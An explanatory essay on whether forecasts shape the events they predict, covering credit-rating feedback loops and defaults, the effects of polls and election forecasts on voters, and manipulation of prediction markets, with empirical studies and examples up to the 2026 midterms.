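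A rating agency partly decides what counts as a default. Many struggling companies persuade lenders to swap their bonds for less valuable ones, and S&P counts this as a default if the company is distressed and gives the lenders materially less than it promised. Such exchanges made up 59% of defaults in 2024. Under its 2009 criteria, S&P would ordinarily treat an exchange as distressed if the company was rated B- or lower, and ordinarily not if it was rated BB- or higher. So the same offer could count as a default for one company and not for another because of the rating S&P had already given. In private lending, Alternative Credit Investor's *Rise in distressed restructurings may have ‘deferred’ private credit stress* (2026) puts the default rate at 1.6% without distressed exchanges and 4.7% with them.

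### Scoring the order

Agencies use the accuracy ratio, or Gini ratio, to summarise how well their grades rank borrowers. One way to calculate it is to pair every company that defaulted with every company that didn't. The ratio is the share of pairs in which the defaulter had the lower grade, minus the share in which it had the higher one. A perfect ranking scores 100% and random grades score about zero.

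Suppose an agency rates two companies CCC, three B and five BBB, and that one CCC company and one B company default. Pairing each of the two defaulters with each of the eight survivors gives 16 pairs. The defaulter has the lower grade in 12 of them and the same grade in three. In the last pair, the B company defaulted and the CCC company survived. The ratio is (12 − 1)/16, or about 69%.

S&P uses a similar measure, based on the area under a curve, and reported 89.4% for 2024. Its long-run average is 83% over one year and 72% over five, since defaults are easier to predict when they are close. A single year's figure can mislead when there are few defaults. In S&P Global Ratings' separate study of financial companies, the ratio rose from 78.1% in 2023 to 96.2% in 2024, with eight defaults each year.

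The ratio would barely change if every grade defaulted twice as often, because it measures only how well the grades rank companies by risk. It can also rise because a grade helped cause a default. If the surviving CCC company's bank sees the grade and calls in its loan, and the company then defaults, the ratio in the example rises from 69% to 90%, although the agency knows no more than before.

### How a downgrade does damage

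The mildest effect of a rating change is on the interest rate, which some loan contracts tie directly to the rating. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) gives the example of a loan that costs 0.15 percentage points over a benchmark rate while the borrower is rated A+ and 0.25 points over it at A. Other contracts have rating triggers, which let lenders demand repayment or collateral if the rating falls below a stated grade. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5% of firms reported having triggers of some kind. Ratings also affect who can hold the debt. Many funds can own only investment-grade bonds, and bank and insurance regulators have often required more capital against lower-rated ones, so a fall from BBB- to BB+, which is below investment grade, forces some holders to sell.

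Enron, an American energy company, had contracts that could force it to repay debt early or post collateral if its rating fell. On 9 November 2001 S&P cut it to BBB-, which let lenders demand early repayment of a $690 million note. Enron disclosed that it would have to repay or secure another $3.9 billion if it fell to junk. On 28 November the agencies cut it to junk, and a rival called off its plan to buy the company. Enron filed for bankruptcy four days later. It had hidden debts and overstated its profits for years, so it would very probably have failed anyway, and the downgrades mostly affected the timing. The default table counts Enron as a miss because it began the year rated BBB+.

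The insurer AIG is harder to classify. It had promised to compensate banks for losses on mortgage securities, and the contracts required it to post more collateral if its own rating fell. On 15 September 2008 all three big agencies downgraded it by two or three notches. AIG estimated that it needed more than $20 billion quickly to meet the resulting collateral demands, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. AIG had lost heavily on mortgages, so the agencies had good reason to downgrade it. But it never stopped paying its creditors, so a default table lists it as a survivor and does not count the downgrades as correct, although they were justified and nearly bankrupted the company.

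### One firm, two accurate ratings

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso 2011; journal version 2013) models a rating agency that wants only to be accurate and a firm whose income varies randomly. The firm's interest payments rise when its rating falls, and its shareholders keep making them as long as keeping the firm going is worth more to them than letting it default. A lower rating therefore leads them to stop paying sooner. That raises the chance of default, so an accurate agency must rate the firm lower still.

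As with probability forecasts, more than one rating can be correct for the same firm. In the invented example below, each grade covers a range of default probabilities, and the third column gives the firm's chance of default once it has that grade and pays the interest that goes with it.

| Grade | Chance of default the grade stands for | Actual chance once the firm has the grade | Actual chance after slightly bad news |
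|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Under 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Second | 2.5% to 4.5% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Third | 4.5% to 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| Bottom | Over 6.5% | 8.0% | 8.6% |

Before the bad news, the top and bottom grades are both accurate, because a firm has a 2% chance of default if it holds the top grade and an 8% chance if it holds the bottom one. The two grades in between are inaccurate, because each raises the firm's interest bill enough to push its chance of default outside that grade's range. Manso calls an agency that picks the high rating "soft" and one that picks the low rating "tough."

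Suppose the agency rates 1,000 identical firms like this one, giving 500 the top grade and 500 the bottom grade. Ten of the top-rated firms default (2%), as do 40 of the bottom-rated firms (8%). As with the newspaper that tossed a coin over identical banks, both grades look right in the default table, and the agency appears to have some skill, with an accuracy ratio of 32%. If it had given every firm the top grade, 20 firms would have defaulted instead of 50, but its accuracy ratio would have been zero because it would not have ranked the firms.

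The last column shows how a small shock can cause a collapse. The news adds only 0.6 points to the chance of default at each grade, but that is enough to push the top grade out of its range. The agency cuts the firm by one notch and finds that the chance of default is now 5.2%, which calls for another cut, and then another. The firm ends at the bottom grade with an 8.6% chance of default. S&P calls this a credit cliff. Someone who saw only the three-notch downgrade might accuse the agency of inattention, even though the top grade was accurate until the news arrived.

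Some firms have only one accurate rating. Manso proves this for the case where the interest rate doesn't depend on the rating, and for a standard model where income grows at a steady average rate with random ups and downs. He finds two accurate ratings in an example where income tends to return to a normal level. In that example, bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the value of the firm's assets under the tough rating and almost nothing under the soft one.

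Manso proposes that the agency put accuracy first and the borrower's survival second, choosing the higher rating when two would both be accurate. He suggests that a fee paid by the borrower for as long as it survives would give the agency this incentive, which partly defends the industry's much-criticised practice of charging the companies it rates. The fee has to be small compared with the value of the agency's reputation. He cites evidence that agencies favoured the large issuers of mortgage securities, where a few customers brought in a lot of business.

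Days after Enron's bankruptcy, S&P explained why it usually left rating triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." It amended this view in 2004. Moody's announced in 2002 that it would test whether firms could survive if their triggers went off. Manso objects that a firm can fail that test and still deserve its high rating, since the triggers go off only if the agency downgrades it.

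The outcome also depends on the wording of the contract. If two agencies rate a firm and the interest it pays depends on the lower rating, only the tough outcome remains in the model, because either agency can make the other's high rating wrong by giving a low one. If the interest depends on the higher rating, only the soft outcome remains. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and eight an average.

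### Measuring the effect of a grade

To measure an agency's influence, researchers need cases where ratings changed but the borrowers did not. In April 1982 Moody's split its grades, so a company rated A became A1, A2 or A3. Kliger and Sarig (2000) found that bond prices moved in the direction of the new label, though Moody's had learned nothing new about the companies. The companies' total value did not change, so bondholders gained what shareholders lost, or the reverse, as one would expect if investors had revised their view of the risk.

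Kisgen and Strahan (2010) isolated the effect of regulation by studying a Canadian agency, Dominion (DBRS), whose ratings were already public when American regulators began to recognise them for regulatory purposes in 2003. Bond yields then fell by about 0.4 percentage points for companies that Dominion rated higher than the other agencies did.

A third approach uses the limit that agencies place on companies in weak countries, which they rarely rate above the government. When the government is downgraded, a strong company at this limit is downgraded too, while a slightly lower-rated company keeps its rating. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* compares the two groups and finds that companies at the limit faced higher borrowing costs and cut investment and borrowing. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a country's best-rated companies may depend more on the government than others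 do.

None of these studies measures extra defaults, and inferring them from higher yields is a large step. An extra 0.4 percentage points on $1 billion of debt costs $4 million a year. A healthy company would hardly notice that, but one already short of cash might. An experiment on defaults would need far more downgrades than occur by chance. When S&P rewrote its criteria for companies, for example, the ratings of only 50 American firms changed, and *Managing for Ratings* reports that 44 of those changes were upgrades. At the usual default rates, six downgrades are too few to show an effect on defaults.

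### When the borrower is a government

Governments default too rarely for a default table to show much about the accuracy of their ratings. The argument over whether ratings influence outcomes was fiercest during the euro-area debt crisis, when agencies cut several countries' ratings by many notches in two years. Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung (2011) estimated how ratings had depended on debt, growth and similar measures before the crisis. They found that Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain got lower ratings than those measures explained, and that even the unexplained part of the ratings raised the interest these countries paid. They concluded that downgrades could push a fairly healthy country towards default.

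The agencies reply that they follow the fundamentals, and that bond markets usually move first. This is a strong defence in the case of Greece. S&P cut it to junk on 27 April 2010, four days after the Greek government asked for a rescue, and Greece did impose losses on its bondholders in 2012. The defence is weaker in general, because investors who expect a downgrade sell before it comes, so prices can move first even when the rating causes the move. However, the part of a downgrade that a statistical model can't explain doesn't prove influence either, since an agency may know things about a country's politics or banks that the model leaves out.

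The effect of a rating depends heavily on the rules that use it, as Portugal's case shows. Moody's cut Portugal to junk in July 2011 and S&P followed in January 2012, but Portugal never defaulted. The European Central Bank (ECB) normally required a minimum rating on bonds that banks offered it as collateral, and it suspended the requirement for Portugal two days after the Moody's cut. Later the ECB again relied on ratings but counted the highest of four, and Dominion still rated Portugal just above junk. In Manso's model, contracts that count the highest rating lead to the soft outcome. Because the ECB helped Portugal, we cannot tell whether Moody's was wrong, as with the American deposit guarantee of 2023.

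Since 2013, European Union law has required agencies to publish most of their sovereign ratings on Fridays after markets close, and to announce the dates a year ahead. In the United States, a 2010 law required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. Both laws reduce an agency's influence without requiring it to change its opinion.

A downgrade that triggers no contract clause can have little effect on prices. On 16 May 2025 Moody's took away the US government's top rating, as S&P had in 2011 and Fitch in 2023. On the next trading day the 30-year Treasury yield briefly passed 5%, but long-term yields ended the day only a few hundredths of a percentage point higher and share prices were almost unchanged. Moody's had based its decision on deficits that were already public, and few investors have to sell a bond because it has fallen one notch from the top.

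### Where the record is weakest

B companies default about twenty times as often as BBB ones, and no plausible interest penalty for a lower rating could produce a gap that wide by itself. Other agencies find a similar pattern. KBRA (2026), a smaller agency, reports that over ten years its speculative-grade borrowers default nearly 18 times as often as its investment-grade ones.

The ranking is most reliable among borrowers of the same kind. The five-year default rate is 0.34% for AAA companies but 3.49% for AAA bonds backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages, so the two AAA ratings can't be compared.

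Default rates are least trustworthy around the grades that trigger contract clauses, especially at the border between BBB- and BB+. The default rate for BB+ companies includes any defaults caused by losing investment grade, and the rate for BBB- companies is low partly because they have avoided that loss. Kraft (2010) also found that agencies are reluctant to downgrade borrowers whose contracts contain rating triggers, which may leave some weak companies in the higher grade. Agencies could publish separate default rates for companies with and without triggers. If downgraded companies with triggers defaulted more often than equally rated companies without them, the difference would give a rough measure of the agency's influence.

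## Do polls and election forecasts change results enough to distort their record?

Voters can react to a poll much as lenders react to a downgrade. A poll estimates how people would vote today, and an election forecast combines polls with other data to give each candidate a probability of winning. Besides the bandwagon and underdog effects that Simon considered, people on either side may stay at home if the result looks settled. Voters whose favourite has no chance may vote tactically for a candidate who could win. Donors, parties and officials also change their plans in response to forecasts.

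Some of these reactions cancel out, and a forecaster's record depends only on their net effect on the result. That effect could be small even if many voters react. Simon proved that a forecaster who knew the size of the effect could allow for it.

### Joining the leader

In an online experiment by Mike Farjam, people voted for real political organisations, and the option that led in the polls gained about 7% of the votes. Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, tested 3,011 Danish voters. Four groups each read an invented newspaper article in which either the large Social Democratic party or the small Conservative party had gained or lost support in a poll. A fifth group read nothing. People who read that a party was gaining were more likely to say they would vote for it than people who read that it was losing or read nothing. Reading that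 a party was losing made no detectable difference compared with reading nothing.

People with firm opinions react less to polls. In 2011, 234 Americans rated their support for three policies, read an invented polling figure for each, and rated them again. Those who read that 80% of the public supported free trade agreements rated them about 13 points higher than those who read 20%. The effects were about half that size or less for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and for public funding of elections, and could have been due to chance. People's views depended least on their party when the issue was free trade. Polls may therefore matter more in a primary between little-known candidates than in a presidential election, where most voters have already picked a side.

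The largest effects come from the laboratory. In Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues' *Can biased polls distort electoral results?*, 375 people voted in groups of 15, with real money at stake, for one of two candidates. Seven voters in each group knew how good the candidates were, and the other eight had to work it out from polls. The researchers took five polls before each election but showed some groups only the two that were best for one candidate. This raised that candidate's vote share by 16 percentage points compared with showing all five. When voters knew how the researchers had picked the polls, the gain was still 6.1 points, although some colleagues had predicted that these voters would turn against the favoured candidate.

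This effect is partly different from joining the winning side, because the eight uninformed voters were using polls as evidence about quality. They had almost no other evidence, whereas real voters have party labels, years of news and their friends' opinions.

Polls change what people expect more easily than how they vote. Barnfield (2023), in *Momentum in the polls raises electoral expectations*, ran six experiments on more than 14,000 people in Britain. Participants rated a party's chances higher if its support had recently risen to its current level, even when the rise was small enough to be sampling error. Barnfield describes the evidence for a bandwagon effect on votes as limited.

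### Choosing a challenger

Polls can have much larger effects when there are more than two candidates. Suppose 40% of voters prefer A, 31% prefer B and 29% prefer C, and that supporters of B and C all dislike A. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins. If a poll shows C last and a third of C's supporters switch to B, B wins with nearly 41%. A forecast that A would win could therefore turn out wrong because it united A's opponents. The poll's ranking of B above C would also look right afterwards, even if sampling error had reversed their true order, because the switch to B would leave C last. Boukouras and colleagues note that polls often helped voters coordinate in earlier laboratory elections with several candidates.

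Thresholds for seats in parliament create similar incentives. Dahlgaard and colleagues mention that the leader of Norway's Socialist Left Party responded to bad polls in 2013 by urging voters to support the party. It won 4.1% of the vote, just above the 4% it needed for a share of the seats that Norway uses to make its results proportional. A forecast that it would miss the threshold would have been wrong, possibly because the bad polls worked as a warning.

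### Staying at home

The best evidence that a settled result keeps people at home comes from French overseas territories, some of which used to vote after the mainland's results were public. A reform in 2005 moved their vote to the day before the mainland's. Rebecca Morton and three colleagues used this change to estimate that knowing the result had cut turnout by about 12 percentage points. Those who still voted were more likely to back the winner. Since a forecast leaves some doubt and those voters had almost none, 12 points is probably near the upper limit for how much a forecast could lower turnout.

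Westwood, Messing and Lelkes argue in *Projecting Confidence* that forecasts stated as probabilities are especially discouraging to voters. They showed 4,151 Americans an invented Senate race. Those who read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. Those who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning, the same forecast in another form, expected 64.6%, a landslide.

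The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the experiment showed underconfidence instead, because people who saw the 87% forecast put the candidate's chance at only about 70%. People did understate the probability, but they also overstated the margin. Part of the difference between the two formats comes from arithmetic rather than confusion. A candidate polling at 52%, with a standard error of 2 points, is only one standard error ahead of a tie. Newspapers used to call this a statistical dead heat, but the candidate has an 84% chance of winning.

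In an experiment by Westwood and colleagues, about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. The researchers therefore ran a game in which voting cost money. In each of five rounds, 1,171 players joined a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. They won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a randomly chosen vote share and probability of winning. Moving the probability 20 points away from even odds cut voting by 3.4%, and moving it 40 points cut it by 6.9%. Changes in the vote share had no detectable effect.

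Those effects could decide a close election, but only if they fell more heavily on one side. In the game, players on the likely losing team abstained about as much as players on the likely winning team. If that happened in a real election, turnout would fall and the lead would hardly change. Westwood and colleagues argue that the effect was lopsided in 2016 because the audience for forecasts leaned towards the Democrats. The main forecasts gave their candidate, Hillary Clinton, a 70% to 99% chance of winning.

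### What happens in real elections

Experiments during real campaigns have mostly found no effect of polls on turnout. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) surveyed voters in 13 states before the 2010 elections for governor. They showed some voters the closest recent poll and others the least close one. The close polls reduced the margin people expected by about 2.8 points, but official records showed no effect on whether they voted. In 2014 the researchers mailed similar polls to about 80,000 households in seven states. Turnout was 53.8% among people who got a close poll and 53.5% among those who got a lopsided one. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 0.8 points.

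Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler studied an even more favourable setting, a special election for the Massachusetts legislature held because the previous one had ended in a tie. They telephoned some voters to remind them of the tie and say that the new race would probably be close too. The calls had no detectable overall effect on turnout, though they may have affected turnout among people who usually vote. The experiment reached only 936 people, so it could have missed a modest effect.

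In Swiss referendums, by contrast, Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues found that close votes had higher turnout only when polls showed they were close, and that the effect was strongest where local newspapers covered those polls most. Gerber and colleagues object that newspapers may print more polls where people already care more about the vote. Bursztyn's group tried to address this by looking at places whose newspapers were written mainly for readers elsewhere.

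Survey and laboratory effects exceed those in the field for several reasons. Dahlgaard and colleagues kept each article on the screen for at least 30 seconds and then asked for a voting intention, which respondents could change without consequence. Their invented polls showed large movements, such as five points for a party on 21%. A real voter may miss a poll, see another that contradicts it, or forget it before election day. Gerber and colleagues couldn't check whether people read their postcards. Players in a $1 laboratory game also lack the party loyalty and sense of civic duty that lead many people to vote even when the result is not in doubt.

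In the field, Gerber and colleagues gave people polling margins, and Westwood and colleagues found that margins had no detectable effect in their game either. The results are therefore compatible, but neither study shows how an 87% forecast affects turnout in a real election.

### Donors, parties and officials

Forecasts may affect results more by influencing campaigns than by influencing voters directly. Turnout is higher in close races, but Gerber and colleagues estimate that voters' own beliefs about closeness explain at most 13% of that relationship. Much of the rest may come from campaigns, which spend more money and contact more people where they expect a close result. In 2026, polls helped the American parties decide where to spend (Stevenson 2026, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*). A forecast that a seat is safe can lead both parties to neglect that seat, which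 usually helps the favourite but occasionally leaves them vulnerable to an upset.

Officials can react to forecasts as well. In October 2016 James Comey, the director of the FBI, told Congress that he was reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later linked that decision to his certainty that she would win. She lost the presidency by losing Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, each by less than one percentage point. If the letter cost her the election, which people still dispute, then confident forecasts of her victory helped to defeat her by influencing Comey, and a randomised trial of how voters respond to forecasts would not detect that effect.

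### What half a point does to a score

Suppose a forecaster expects the leader to win by 3 points, and such forecasts have a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the leader wins 77% of the time. If publishing "77%" reduces the expected lead to 2.5 points, the leader wins only 73% of the time. This would happen if 1% of the leader's supporters stayed home and everyone else voted. The table compares this case with no effect and with a bandwagon effect of the same size.

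| Effect of publishing 77% | Leader's real chance | Error | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader loses half a point | 73% | 0.002 | 0.195 | 0.197 |
| No effect | 77% | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Leader gains half a point | 81% | 0.001 | 0.154 | 0.156 |

The score changes almost entirely because the forecast makes the race more or less uncertain. Being wrong by 4 points worsens the score very little. The forecaster also has little to gain from exaggerating to influence the race. If the bandwagon grows in proportion to the forecast's distance from 50%, an honest forecaster would publish about 81%, and one who cared only about the score would publish about 86%, which would improve the expected score by only 0.002.

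If the whole effect in Westwood and colleagues' game carried over to a real election, but only among the leader's supporters, a 77% forecast would keep about 4.6% of them at home. The lead would shrink to about 0.6 points, and the leader would win only 56% of the time. An effect this large would ruin a forecaster's record, but the field evidence makes it unlikely.

### The 2026 midterms

Ordinary polling errors are much larger than half a point. Morris (2026) examines the November 2026 US congressional elections in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. Polls from the final three weeks had the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, and they won it by about 14. Across all the races he examined, they beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. The polls were about 9 points off in the Texas and North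 Carolina Senate races and almost 10 off in Georgia's.

Polling error also varied widely by pollster. In six Senate races officially rated toss-ups, the final polls from the *New York Times* and Siena missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points, while Emerson's missed by an average of 7.15 in the four it polled, according to Stevenson's *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*.

The forecasts of who would win looked better. The table gives final probabilities from Morris's *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026) and the average Brier score calculated from them. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome.

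| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% | 0.017 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% | 0.022 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% | 0.030 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% | 0.032 |
| *The Economist* | about 92% | 50% | 0.13 |

Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, so he was grading his own work. The ranking is also weak evidence because it rests on two results that the same national swing decided. A Democratic supporter who knew nothing about polls but was certain the party would win both chambers would have scored a perfect 0. The *New York Times* compared forecasts over the whole campaign and found that markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign but did better near election day, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026).

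Months of forecasts of a Democratic victory might have discouraged Republicans and so added to the size of the Democrats' win. Morris explains the miss more simply, arguing that pollsters' models of who was likely to vote gave too much weight to who had voted in the past. Among people who told his poll in September and October that they would definitely vote, Democrats already led by about 15 points, close to the final result. The miss can therefore be explained without a late reaction to the forecasts, though an earlier reaction is still possible. A bandwagon within each race fits the results badly, because Democrats won the Texas governorship and a South Carolina Senate seat even though Stevenson found that Republicans led the final polling averages in both.

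### How long it takes to rank forecasters

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it would take to show that one forecaster is better than another. A forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time needs 24 presidential elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a pundit who tosses a coin. Distinguishing good forecasters from each other takes much longer. If the favourite really has an 89% chance in every election, a forecaster who says 89% needs 2,588 years to be reasonably sure of a better Brier score than one who says 85%.

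The half-point effect also creates a gap of about 4 points, between 77% and 73%. By the same method, a forecaster who correctly allowed for that effect would need more than 5,000 years to pull ahead of one who ignored it.

Scoring every state separately helps less than it seems to, because forecasts tend to miss in the same direction everywhere. In 2026 Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. Grimmer and colleagues show that if a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections, and the correlation between its errors in any two states is ρ, the variance of its measured accuracy is

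σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance for a single state. Adding states shrinks only the first term. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty states provide about as much information as five independent ones.

Grimmer and colleagues ran a simulation that treated the 2020 forecast from the website FiveThirtyEight as the exact truth. Even then, it took 56 to 88 years of state-level Brier scores to reliably distinguish that forecast from four rivals. They also assumed that elections never change, so the real wait would be longer. They concede that a forecaster's record in congressional races might provide more evidence, but doubt that skill there carries over to presidential elections.

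Forecasters could learn faster by comparing the predicted lead with the actual one instead of counting winners. With a standard error of 4 points per race, a study would need about 500 independent races to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift. Even then, the shift could come from errors in the polls, which underestimated Donald Trump's support in three presidential elections in a row.

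## When does a prediction market shape the event it prices?

A prediction market publishes a forecast as a price. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest, list contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At 30 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and someone who thinks it has a 20% chance expects to gain 10 cents by selling. Their trades move the price until the two sides balance, and people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance.

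People may react to a prediction market's price as they react to a poll. But a trader, unlike a voter, can move the price by spending money and can profit by changing the event. A market's record can therefore reflect its traders' influence on events as well as their ability to predict them.

The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 how far a market's price can differ from its traders' average belief. If traders have equal budgets, care only about expected profit and stake everything, a price of 70 cents means that 70% of them put the chance above 70%. Their average belief could then be anywhere from 49% to 91%. More cautious traders bet less when the price is close to what they believe, which brings the price closer to the average belief.

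Researchers score a market price the way they score any other probability. In August 2026 Kalshi's traders gave Francesca Hong a 95% chance of winning a primary for governor of Wisconsin. She lost, so that price has a Brier score of 0.90. Fortune (2026) quotes a Kalshi founder's reply that "5% is not 0%", which is fair because one in twenty such favourites should lose. Researchers also ask whether someone who believed a rival forecast would have made money trading against the market.

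### How accurate are the prices?

Much of the early case for markets came from the Iowa Electronic Markets, an academic exchange where each trader can invest at most $500. Joyce Berg and two colleagues compared its prices with 964 polls from five presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. That comparison favors the market because polls measure current opinion rather than forecast the result. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien found that polls did better than Iowa's prices once they adjusted the polls for how leads usually change during a campaign.

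The evidence for 2024 is conflicting. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 markets and found that 93% of PredictIt's did better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's, according to *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026). PredictIt was the smallest of the three and limited each trader to $850 per contract.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found nearly the reverse for the presidential race, using data that Kalshi supplied. The four markets without a cap had average daily Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185, while PredictIt did worse at 0.219 and three poll-based models did worse still at 0.241 to 0.252. But this is a single election. Giving Trump a 59% chance every day would have scored 0.168, and giving him 51% would have scored 0.240. If Harris had won, the 51% forecast would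 have scored better. Clinton and Huang's percentages cover many more events, but the platforms listed different questions, and a platform with more lopsided races will be right more often.

Crane and Strumpf also found an exception in 24 House districts, where Kalshi's traders spent under $250,000 in total. Prices there scored 0.241, barely better than forecasting 50% every time, while FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192.

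Markets on economic data have a good record. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, found that Kalshi's prices predicted the Fed's interest rate 150 days ahead about as well as professional forecasters did. They predicted headline inflation better than the Bloomberg consensus, and unemployment about equally well. On the day before every Fed meeting since 2022, the outcome traders thought most likely was the one that happened. The Fed may deserve some of the credit for this, because it tells markets what it is planning and generally dislikes surprising them.

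*Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) found that Polymarket's prices outscored Nate Silver's model on House races in the 2026 midterms. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts, reported that the firm's own forecasters beat Polymarket on 16 Senate races. They averaged 0.086 and Polymarket averaged 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided. Much of the gap came from a few close races such as Iowa, where the firm's forecasters gave the winner 52% and Polymarket's traders gave him 43%.

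### Reacting to the price

Nechepurenko argues that a visible price can help people coordinate. Many donors may privately doubt a candidate but hold back because they don't know whether others share the doubt. A public number with money behind it gives them something to act on together. He expects the effect to be strongest when a price change lasts, many traders are behind it, and there is no rival number. He also expects donors, party officials and journalists to respond much more than voters do.

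Nechepurenko's main example is Joe Biden's withdrawal in 2024. On Polymarket, the chance that Biden would leave the race reportedly rose from about 19% before his June debate with Trump to roughly 50% the next day. Donors and party leaders could react to the price as well as to the debate. Nechepurenko does not say that the price caused the withdrawal, since the same people were also reading polls, talking to each other and watching the debate. To isolate the price's effect, a researcher would need something that moved the price without changing anything else.

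Nechepurenko proposes an index of a price change's social force, which multiplies the change's persistence, how one-sided the trading was, and how widely it was spread among traders. Trump's price rose 11 points after the debate, but only 2 points of that gain remained four hours later, so the index is about 0.15. After the July assassination attempt, his price rose by almost the same amount and stayed there, so the index is about 0.68. These numbers are rough, because Nechepurenko had no direct figures for how concentrated the trading was and judged its one-sidedness by eye. He also didn't test whether donors responded more in July. And since one-sided trading raises the index, a manipulator who spread purchases over many accounts could score highly.

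More worryingly, he also observed that people paid most attention to Polymarket's presidential odds between June and August 2024, when the market was still thin enough for small orders to move the price a long way. By October, the price was much harder to move.

Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News*, a review of the evidence by the political scientist Andrew Hall, concludes that bandwagon and complacency effects on voters are typically small. It relies largely on the field experiments on close elections that found little or no effect on turnout. Those experiments gave people polls or past results, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of prices, and they did not study donors. Hall discloses consulting income from a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi.

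### Buying a better price

People have still tried to move prices for political effect. Before Berlin's 1999 state election, a newspaper published daily prices from a market on each party's share of the vote. The Free Democrats stood at 4.23%, just below the 5% they needed for seats. Their local headquarters emailed members, saying that many citizens took the prices for poll results and asking them to buy the party's contracts. The party won 2.2% of the vote, so any contracts members bought didn't get it into parliament.

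Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied similar attempts at manipulation on the Iowa markets during the 2000 campaign. In one case, according to Free Systems, a trader repeatedly placed very large orders for one candidate. The price jumped each time, but other traders sold until it fell back, and the manipulator lost money. On 23 October 2012, a large order on the InTrade exchange raised Mitt Romney's price from about 41 cents to nearly 49, but the increase soon reversed. Nobody has confirmed who placed the order or why.

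Some theory suggests that manipulators can improve accuracy. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a trader who buys at silly prices gives money away, which rewards others for studying the event. This works only if the others recognise that the price is silly. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with one very rich, biased trader and found that the distortion was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn. In the simplest case the price is the average belief weighted by money, so a trader who has a tenth of the money and overrates a candidate by 30 points raises the price by 3 points.

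It is also hard to tell a manipulator from a better-informed trader. In October 2024 a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Trump and pushed up Trump's price on Polymarket. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that someone was probably manipulating the market. Crane and Strumpf report that he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. The trader wanted to make money, had commissioned private polls, and profited from his bets.

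The cost of moving a price depends mainly on how many people are ready to trade against you. In December 2025 Hall calculated that raising JD Vance's price in the 2028 presidential race from 30 to 33 cents would take a little over $30,000, and he expected other traders to reverse the move at once. Most markets on the 2026 midterms had far less trading. *Gambling on Democracy* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) examined 7,466 of them in August. On Polymarket, 87% had traded less than $10,000, and in 69% of those with open orders, $100 was enough to move the price by 5 cents or more.

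The top 1% of Polymarket wallets accounted for 68% of the money traded, and ten wallets for 17%. One person can own several wallets, so real concentration may be higher. Concentrated trading isn't necessarily bad for accuracy. Crane and Strumpf found that on Kalshi in 2024, traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of the places where they lived had no bearing on which candidate they backed. But those traders can correct a price only if they are watching the market.

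Thin markets are cheap to move, and their prices might also matter most. Donors already know a lot about presidential candidates but may know almost nothing about a House challenger. *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026) describes officials' fear that a candidate could place bets to raise their own odds, then use those odds to raise money or win endorsements. A fake poll could serve the same purpose without any trading. One appeared in August 2026, though *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) reports that it may not have been an attempt to rig the markets.

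### Changing the result

A trader who already holds a contract can profit by changing the event, or the measurement that decides who gets paid, even if nobody reacts to the contract's price. In November 2025 someone made an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of the front in Ukraine, which Polymarket was using to settle a bet on whether Russia would take the town of Myrnohrad. Shortly before the bet closed, the edited map showed a Russian advance that had not happened, and the bet paid out as if it had. In 2026 French police investigated suspected tampering with a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris used to settle bets on the day's highest temperature.

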